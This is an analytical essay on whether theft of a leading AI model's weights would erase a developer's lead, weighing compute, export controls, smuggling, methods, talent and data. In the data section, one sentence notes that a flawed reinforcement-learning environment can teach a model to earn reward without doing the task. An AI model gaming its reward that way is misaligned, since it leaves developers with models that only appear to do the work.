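The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American leaders, are growing faster than that by taking a larger share of the market, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

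If the world's total compute triples in 2026, Chinese companies will need about 5.6 million more H100-equivalents during the year to keep their 14% share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make about 880,000, less than a sixth of that. Nvidia will make 23 million. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can buy far fewer chips with what they earn.

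Not everyone expects the gap to widen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of compute, measured by electric power, will rise from 11% now to about 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. Both views could be right if China loses ground until about 2028 and then regains it.

### Chinese chips and American export rules

Huawei's output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Its processors are also slower than Nvidia's, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines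 out of China. The newest runs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Stacking processor layers may help from 2030, but Nvidia plans to do the same two years earlier.

Imports could change the ratio much sooner. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US reviews licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. It limits sales of each product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American users. The change opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200, which counts as about one H100-equivalent. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also have doubled China's total in ChinaTalk's estimate and cut the ratio between countries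 from five to about 2.5, though the effect on the much larger totals of late 2026 would be smaller. TIME reported that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, so an American licence doesn't guarantee delivery.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total and as much compute as xAI had. The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. Indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of almost 300,000, to which the researchers add a guess at how much smuggling went undetected. Reports from the grey market inside China give the number of sellers and the size of their orders. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that gets detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

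A newer figure suggests the true amount is in the upper part of this range or has grown since. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

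Renting was legal until November 19, 2026, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or stop.

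If the rule took away everything Chinese companies rent, the ratio between countries would rise from five to eight, adding about two and a half months to the lead at tenfold growth. The loss could be more serious than that, because the rented chips include some of the best that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk doubts that they can train large models on these chips, because of the delay over long distances. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. That report is stronger evidence than ChinaTalk's general doubt because it describes actual training runs. The rule is provisional and open for comment until January, and its effect will depend on enforcement, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that cloud companies have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion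 of business.

The same rule formally abolished an American export category for model weights. The government had announced the category in January 2025 and decided that May not to enforce it. Its abolition does not affect theft, which would have bypassed licensing anyway.

### What the chips are for

Developers use compute for final training runs, for experiments and for running finished models, and a theft changes the value of each.

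The theft spares the thief one final training run, or several if it was far behind, but the thief still has to do a training run for the next model. Large runs work best with many chips in one place, which is hard to arrange for a country that gets part of its supply in small lots. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time, according to the smuggling report.

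The theft does little to reduce the need for experiments, which take most of a developer's compute. A leader with ten times the compute can still test many more ideas, and test them at a scale closer to the final run's.

After the theft, the thief's demand for compute rises most for running models, because every chip it owns could be running the best model in the world instead of a weaker one. This work can be spread over many small sites, and some of China's chips are better suited to it than their H100-equivalent count suggests. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow, but ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models, thanks to its fast memory. If each H20 counted as one H100 for this purpose, Chinese companies would have about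 4.1 million units, and the ratio between countries would be 3.5 instead of 5. A thief would then be closer to the leader in using the stolen model than in training its successor.

The leader also uses some of its chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research, though the customers' payments finance its next chips. A thief that keeps its stolen model secret has no customers for it and can use it entirely for its own purposes.

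### Do running costs protect the leader?

Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights are worth less when running a model is expensive. He was writing when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs brought only modest gains, while OpenAI's new reasoning models improved when given more compute at the time of use. He considers what follows if pretraining stays at about the level of GPT-4 and the compute used for each task grows a hundredfold.

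In that case, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls by a factor of about four every year. Running the model as widely as leading models are used would cost the thief much more than the training it avoided. The same chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies as before, so a thief with few chips could run few copies.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Suppose both sides run the same stolen model on the same number of tasks, and the leader can use five times as much compute on each. The leader's copies then perform like a model with about three times the pretraining compute (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1). If pretraining compute grows tenfold a year, this gives the leader an advantage of almost six months, compared with 8.4 months before the theft. On these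 assumptions, the theft would close less than a third of the lead even on the first day.

The estimated advantage depends mostly on the assumption that both sides work on the same number of tasks, and a thief has no reason to do that. Ord points out in the essay's discussion of regulation that someone who needs a model for only a few important tasks could use 100,000 times the normal compute on each and suddenly get results that would otherwise take a new generation of models. Many methods stop improving long before that, but OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as a small reasoning model.

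Some valuable tasks don't need a large budget. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A state that stole a much better model could easily afford to run it for this kind of work. But a shortage of chips would hold the state back, as Ord describes, if it wanted to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of copies as AI researchers for months.

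The argument also depends on when developers use the compute. Ord discusses a second possibility, in which a developer lets its model think for a long time during training and then trains the next version on the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It used its network to search many moves ahead, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process with the improved network. A thief who copies weights trained this way gets the benefit of the search without having to run it, so heavier use of compute can make a stolen file more valuable as well as less. Pretraining has also improved since Ord wrote, as OpenAI's figures for its falling loss show.

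### The predicted lag and the measured one

The lag formula uses both a compute ratio and an annual growth rate, G. OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year, so G would be 4 if methods never improved. If better methods multiply the value of that compute by 2.5 each year, G is 10, and the faster progress of 2026 could justify a G closer to 30. At G = 10, the formula predicts a lag of 8.4 months for the fivefold ratio between countries and 12 months for a tenfold ratio between developers.

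Most measurements are lower. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, finds an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks at some point after January 2025. It found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

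These figures measure the same kind of lag as the formula, so we can invert the formula to find the ratio of effective compute that would produce each lag.

| Measured lag | G = 4 | G = 10 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 5.6 | 12.8 |

If the leader has ten times the compute and G is 10, a lag of 93 days implies that followers get about 5.5 times as much out of each chip as the simple model allows. With a nine-month lag, this unexplained factor falls to 1.8, and it disappears if G is also raised to 30. Estimates of how much knowledge leaks from leaders to followers therefore depend heavily on which measurement one believes.

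The private tests deserve more weight, since developers can tune their models to public ones, knowingly or not. This tuning probably explains some of the apparent closeness of Chinese models. The direction of other errors is harder to determine. If the leader withholds its best model, its lead is larger than comparisons of released models can show. But Anthropic observes that Chinese developers are also starting to withhold their best models, in which case open-weight models understate what China has. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, may also have more compute than the tenfold ratio assumes.

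These errors probably don't explain everything. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers save compute through such copying and distillation. The evidence seems to support an effective advantage of two to five times where the chips alone would give ten.

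More chips also don't guarantee a smaller lag. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. How much of that compute Amazon uses for its own models is unknown, but the case suggests that a developer's position can't be inferred from its owner's stock of chips alone.

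How quickly a robbed leader recovers depends on how this knowledge reaches its rivals. If leaked knowledge simply makes each of the thief's chips more productive, the effective ratio of about 1.8 also determines the speed of recovery. With G = 10, the leader would regain about 62% of its three-month lead (a little under two months) in six months, and would need more than thirteen months to regain 90%. The claim that a robbed leader can rebuild its lead would then fail for any developer with a short training cycle, although the lead at stake would be small.

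But the lag may instead be mostly the time it takes to work out how the leader built a newly released model and then train a copy for perhaps three months. In that case, the leader regains its whole lead as soon as it releases a successor that the thief hasn't stolen, because the thief can't start copying it until that day. Both explanations fit a lag of about three months before the theft, and we can't tell from present figures which is right.

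## What researchers, methods and data add

Most measurements show followers lagging the leader by less than the difference in chips alone would imply, and leaked knowledge is one likely reason. Knowledge that has not leaked helps the leader after a theft. If the leader has better methods, staff or data than the thief, its advantage is larger than its chips suggest, and the stolen weights contain little of what produces that extra advantage. The size of the effect depends on how much AI progress comes from something other than more compute, and on how much of that the leader can keep to itself.

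### How much progress comes from methods

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less training compute each year's models need to reach a fixed level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Amodei guessed fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred threefold from falling prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including gains from post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, concedes that one of them may be as much as nine times too fast.

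The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, methods account for roughly half of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their share is larger if compute grows more slowly.

| Yearly gain from methods | Share of progress if compute grows fivefold | Share if compute doubles |
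|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 61% |
| 6 | 53% | 72% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% |

Recent evidence from Anthropic fits the right-hand column better. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better methods have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. These Claude models therefore used less than about five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of less than about 1.7-fold a year.

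The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the limit includes post-training. But a commenter there points out that "most" models need not include the largest ones, and guesses that one of those, Fable 5, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even that would mean training compute has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since GPT-4. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, because it wants American AI laws to apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and its disclosure supports that case.

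A training run of 10²⁶ operations is not large by current standards. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32,000 of them could finish the run in three months if training uses 40% of that speed. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and could in principle finish it in five weeks. A shortage of chips for the final run therefore can't be stopping Chinese developers from training such a model.

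Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Many of the best-known advances, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Part of what looks like an advantage in methods therefore comes from an earlier advantage in compute.

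More compute also raises the value of some methods, as in the mixture-of-experts example. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a developer with five times the compute gets about twice the benefit from the same design. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total gain from this and later improvements exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes. That total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Still, the effect of scale is one possible explanation for how measured progress could be so fast when researchers have changed relatively little. For example, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improves tenfold a year,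 the newer model should be about a million times as efficient.

### Private methods and shared ones

Methods could account for most of the progress in AI and still contribute nothing to a lead, if every developer had the same ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

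log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

For example, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, and the developer term what one company does better than others year after year. The remainder is specific to each model.

Over the whole period, shared methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The effect specific to each developer was often larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much, but the largest advantages were mostly in small models. At the frontier, compute explained 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of the performance of the best late one. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior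 access to compute.

Their result fits the years they studied better than 2026. They calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, a measure suited to pretraining. Their late frontier model is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly by making it bigger. Kaplan's article gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index.

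| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining by a wide margin, yet o1 and o3 both beat it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive Sonnet models had the same loss (0.279), but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Someone who stole o3's weights would get its full 22-point gain over GPT-4o, but not the procedure for producing another 22 points.

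At least one leading developer believes it has methods its rivals lack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company may overrate its own secrets, and the redactions don't show how long those secrets would last.

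One case suggests that a method can take about a year to spread fully, even when everyone knows the basic idea. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum page begun that year and still updated, reports that the scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The usual explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents began to help its staff, but nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and that Anthropic did so later. If nostalgebraist is right, the several developers who copied o1 within months had the idea but not yet most of its benefit. A leader that moves at double speed for a year while its rival doesn't will gain a lead worth twelve months of the rival's progress.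 At tenfold yearly growth, doubling its chips would add only 3.6 months.

### What better methods are worth after a theft

Suppose the leader has five times the thief's chips, as in the worked example, and also gets three times as much from each chip because of private methods. Its effective advantage is then fifteenfold, and with G = 10 its lead before the theft is 14.1 months instead of 8.4. The table shows how many months of lead the leader regains if the thief takes only the weights, and if the thief also has the leader's methods and immediately learns each new one.

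| Cycles since the theft | Thief has the weights only | Thief has the weights and all methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Long run | 14.1 | 8.4 |

With better methods, the leader rebuilds its lead faster, measured in months, but regains a smaller share of its old lead in the first cycle (51% instead of 63%) because that lead was longer. In the right-hand column, it never regains more than 60%. The stolen weights matter little after a few cycles, but the thief's access to methods matters for as long as it lasts.

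A single theft of methods is much less serious than continuing access. If methods improve sixfold a year, a threefold advantage equals a head start of a little over seven months. A thief who copied every method on one day, then learned new ones with the usual delay, would be seven months behind on methods again seven months later. To hold the leader to the figures in the right-hand column, the thief would need a source inside the company or a steady supply of recruits from it.

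Methods are far easier to steal than chips. Some can be explained in a short conversation, while a thief with a fifth of the leader's chips would have to buy four more for every one it owns to catch up, and export controls restrict such purchases. The leader's advantage in methods may therefore be the easiest to lose, even if it is also the one that restores its lead fastest.

### Why algorithmic insights are hard to protect

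Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of algorithmic insights includes ways of designing and training networks, post-training methods, and techniques for running models faster or getting better results from them. It also includes ways of cleaning and selecting data, but not the datasets themselves.

In their account, a thief can use a stolen model at once, while a stolen insight helps it build one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make every later language model they built much more useful, provided they had the compute, data and engineers to train one. Insights are therefore worth more to a rival that has these resources.

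Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks. A short idea is easier to steal than a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. An idea that many employees need for their work can leak through more people than one known only to a small team. It also matters whether the insight exists in documents, in software or only in someone's head, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Anyone who used a reasoning model could tell that such models existed, for example, but a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace.

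These properties have little to do with how valuable an insight is. The attention mechanism on which the transformer is built was among the most valuable insights, and an eavesdropper could have learned it from a phone call. The 20 experts RAND consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers of every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it, which slows research.

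An insight's value also depends on how long it stays useful before someone finds a better one or discovers the same one independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can range from weeks to years. They don't estimate an average, although the average would largely determine how much private methods add to a lead.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast in *Situational Awareness* that within a few years, secret breakthroughs in methods would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could protect these secrets, but predicted that without much better security they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026.

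If methods improve at a steady rate and each stays private for a fixed time, the leader's advantage equals the progress made in that time. A tenfold advantage therefore requires each method to stay private for as long as it takes methods to improve tenfold.

| Yearly gain from methods | Months of secrecy for a tenfold advantage | Months for a hundredfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 31 |
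| 10 | 12 | 24 |

His multiples are therefore possible, but only for developers who keep their secrets for one to four years, and none seems to have done so. At G = 10, a tenfold advantage in both methods and chips would give a lead of 24 months, while the measured lag of open-weight models is three to nine months. Counting unreleased models lengthens the lag somewhat, but the total is still far below two years. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's index, less than the 9.5 points its released models had gained since June.

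This counts against the forecast that American developers would be years ahead, but not against Aschenbrenner's conditional claim. He said the developers' secrets would be worth that much if they protected them, and he expected a short lag if they didn't. There is no public confirmation that China obtained the key breakthroughs by espionage, and it may have had little need to, because several developers reproduced the reasoning model, the most important new idea of the period, after seeing that it worked. Aschenbrenner had correctly named reinforcement learning as a likely successor to simple scaling. Unless the American secrets leaked unnoticed, he was wrong that China would be stuck without them once it ran out of useful text to train on.

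He was more optimistic than RAND's experts about protecting secrets. He thought only dozens of people at a company needed the important details of any one breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though their staff could ruin them by talking to a competitor for an hour. But a trading firm can keep its whole method private, while an AI developer sells access to models that rivals can study.

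### Researchers

A theft of weights leaves the leader's staff in place, and some of what they know is not written down. Even a thief with the leader's written instructions might need months of trial and error to make them work.

The case for a lasting American advantage rests partly on pay and migration. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so some of the people China educates end up working in the United States. The United States also recruits researchers from other countries, such as Ilya Sutskever, who was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and studied in Canada.

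China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, according to the AI Futures Project. It also has laboratories that invent methods as well as copy them. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work, since less is lost when a risky experiment fails in a small training run. But DeepSeek published both methods, so American developers could use them too.

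For the few hundred people who decide how a leading model is trained, evidence on pay and migration is more relevant than the number of graduates. That evidence favours the United States for now, but the advantage depends on foreign researchers wanting to live there. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked whether news of deportations would deter some of them. China could also raise salaries much faster than it could build a modern chip industry.

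Even a large difference in talent may add little to a lead. The AI Futures Project argues that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The same need would limit what better researchers can do for an American leader. If they improved its methods sixfold a year while the thief's researchers managed fivefold, the leader would gain a factor of 1.2 each year. That is about one month of lead when progress is tenfold a year. After three years the leader would be almost three months further ahead, provided none of its methods leaked.

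Some methods would leak when researchers change employers. The AI Futures Project describes companies hiring their competitors' best people and then questioning them about technical secrets. The previous employer still has the method, but it loses exclusive use of it and a researcher who might have found the next one. Hiring can also help the leader, since Epoch AI notes that researchers move between smaller and larger developers in both directions. A Chinese state project that recruited only at home would gain much less from such moves than a private company in San Francisco.

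### Data

Much of the progress credited to better methods comes from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the gain.

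The largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the experiment would have missed much of the benefit of methods that are more effective at large scale. Patel and Han also used only public data. Their result shows how valuable good data can be, but it doesn't show that the leader has good data that its rivals lack.

Spending is better evidence that data helps. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some of this money pays experts, such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, to write difficult tasks, solve them and grade a model's attempts. Some of it buys reinforcement learning environments, each of which is a task in a simulated workplace, such as a software project with a bug, with a program that checks whether the model has succeeded.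 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of them. A large, well-tested collection is hard to assemble because a single mistake in how an environment awards points can teach a model to earn them without doing the task.

A stolen weight file contains what the model learned, but not the data and methods used to train it. A thief needs those, or substitutes for them, to train a better model.

Environments for programming and mathematics are the easiest to replace, because the stolen model can write new tasks and software can check the answers. The thief can even train the model on solutions better than its usual work. If it solves a problem only once in fifty attempts, a checking program can pick out that solution for training. The failed attempts also use compute, so a leader with more chips can do more of this. Environments are also software, so a thief who gains access to the leader's code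 may be able to copy them too.

Where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, expert judgement is harder to regenerate. A stolen model can grade legal advice or medical reasoning about as well as the leader's experts taught it to, but it will repeat their mistakes and its own. Improving on that requires new experts. China's large number of graduates is an advantage here because this work needs many competent specialists, not just a few exceptional researchers. A state with enough money could probably build its own supply of experts, but it would have to find and train them first, while the leader already has suppliers.

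A thief can't use the stolen model to recreate its usage data, the record of what customers ask for and where the model fails them. The model can generate plausible requests, but it can't show which ones people will make or what they will do with the answers. Chinese developers have their own customers, whose requests show what people want from AI but not how the stolen model fails when people rely on it. To find that out, the thief would have to put the model into a public product, where the leader might recognise it.

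## What a thief can build from a stolen model

The closure argument begins with the thief's savings. The leader paid for the experiments, data and training, so the thief can start from the stolen model with its own compute unused. The worked example assumed that none of this compute is wasted, but research on further training suggests that assumption is somewhat too generous to the thief.

A thief can run the stolen model as it is, pretrain it further, give it more reinforcement learning, or use it to generate training data or to train a network of the thief's own design.

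### Running the model as it is

Running the model gives the thief the leader's capability for the price of chips and electricity. But a thief who did nothing else would make no further progress. In the worked example, the leader's next model has five times the training of the stolen one, so at G = 10 the leader would be 8.4 months ahead again after one cycle. The stolen model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data, although the thief can connect it to a search engine.

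Before the thief can use the model, it has to get the model working on its own hardware. There is no public measurement of how long this takes with a stolen model. The nearest case is Cursor's legal use of Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2026. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on those weights and had it out by March of that year, so running the base model, retraining it and releasing the result took less than three months.

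Cursor had advantages that a thief might lack. It could choose its base model, and it picked Kimi partly because the model would run efficiently. It also had training software from earlier versions of Composer. Even so, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a lot of low-level work. The company wrote its own code to run the main calculations on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers in one part of the process made training fail after about a hundred steps. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, and tiny rounding differences between the software that ran it and the software that trained it could change which parts of the network it used. Cursor had to record which parts were used when the model ran and use the same ones during training.

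A thief with Nvidia chips and the leader's code might get the stolen model running in weeks or a few months. Moving a model designed for Nvidia or Google hardware to Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because engineers would have to rework it for the new chips without help from the people who designed it.

At G = 10, a cycle in the worked example lasts 8.4 months. If the thief spends three of those months adapting the stolen model, the leader regains 69% of its lead in the first cycle, up only from 63% with no adaptation. If adaptation takes the whole cycle, the leader regains its entire lead, because the thief has not improved on the stolen model by the time the successor appears. The leader also keeps its full lead during adaptation, because the thief still has only its old model.

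### Further pretraining

The most obvious way to improve a stolen model is to continue its pretraining on more text. The thief needs compute and data to do this, and the improvement depends on how thoroughly the leader trained the model.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured these returns in more than 450 training runs. They trained small language models on web text, then trained them further on computer code or mathematics, or enlarged them and continued on the original kind of text. They varied the amount of text in both stages and found that this formula fitted the final loss best:

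loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the amounts of text in the original and further training, measured in tokens (word fragments). E is the floor, and the other constants are positive numbers fitted to the data. More original training gives the further training a better start, which is the benefit the thief steals. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional batch of text helps less.

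Liew and Kato mention that further training would stop helping altogether if the original training reached 10¹⁷ tokens, though they expect the formula to fail well before that. Taken literally, this figure means the exponent is proportional to 17 minus the base-10 logarithm of D₁. That difference is 7 for a model trained on ten billion tokens and 4 for one trained on ten trillion, so the exponent falls by more than 40%. This is only an illustration, because the largest models in the experiments had one billion parameters (weights), about a thousandth as many as Kimi K2.5.

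Enlarging a model worked less well than training it further at the same size. Liew and Kato doubled a model of half a billion parameters by stacking a copy of its layers on top, and compared it with a new model of the larger size. The enlarged model was better after a little further training, but with more training its progress slowed and the new model overtook it. They counted only the second stage of training, which fits the case of a thief, who did not have to train the base model. A stolen base model is therefore most useful to someone with little compute to add, and it can become a handicap for someone with a lot.

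The thief also lacks the leader's training data and earlier versions of the model. Models trained on new text tend to forget old skills, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original data. Liew and Kato used a quarter in one set of runs. A thief would have to find a substitute, which should be easy for ordinary web text and harder for data the leader bought or made. The leader can also resume from a version saved before developers began reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights, as they do at the end of training. This avoids some of the harm of making the adjustments larger again, but Liew and Kato found the same diminishing returns with such versions, so the leader's advantage may be small.

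### Further reinforcement learning

A thief can continue reinforcement learning where the leader stopped if it has a supply of tasks that a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do.

The usual test is to give the model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model usually solves the problem on its first attempt instead of needing dozens. That is very useful, but the model could already find the solution. Training adds a new ability only if the model starts to solve problems it would practically never have solved before.

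Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied this first on a very small scale. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common in the training data than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. This narrowed the range of images the network could classify within several attempts. Training on the rare digits widened the range for a while, until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not have this problem. The more uneven the original data, the longer the pretrained network took to learn the rare digits.

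They found something similar in language models. When they mixed easy and hard problems, the models improved mostly on the easy ones. Training on the hard problems did more to extend the models' abilities, but prolonged training on them hurt performance on the easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can add abilities where the base model is weak, and that forgetting can cancel the gains where it is already strong. A leader will have trained its best model hardest in mathematics, programming and research, the skills a thief is most likely to want. If their explanation holds at the frontier, the leader will already have made the easiest improvements to the model the thief steals.

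Cursor's results are more encouraging for the thief. Its model improved both on average and on the best of several attempts, so its training seems to have added abilities. The table compares Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2 on three programming tests.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
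| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

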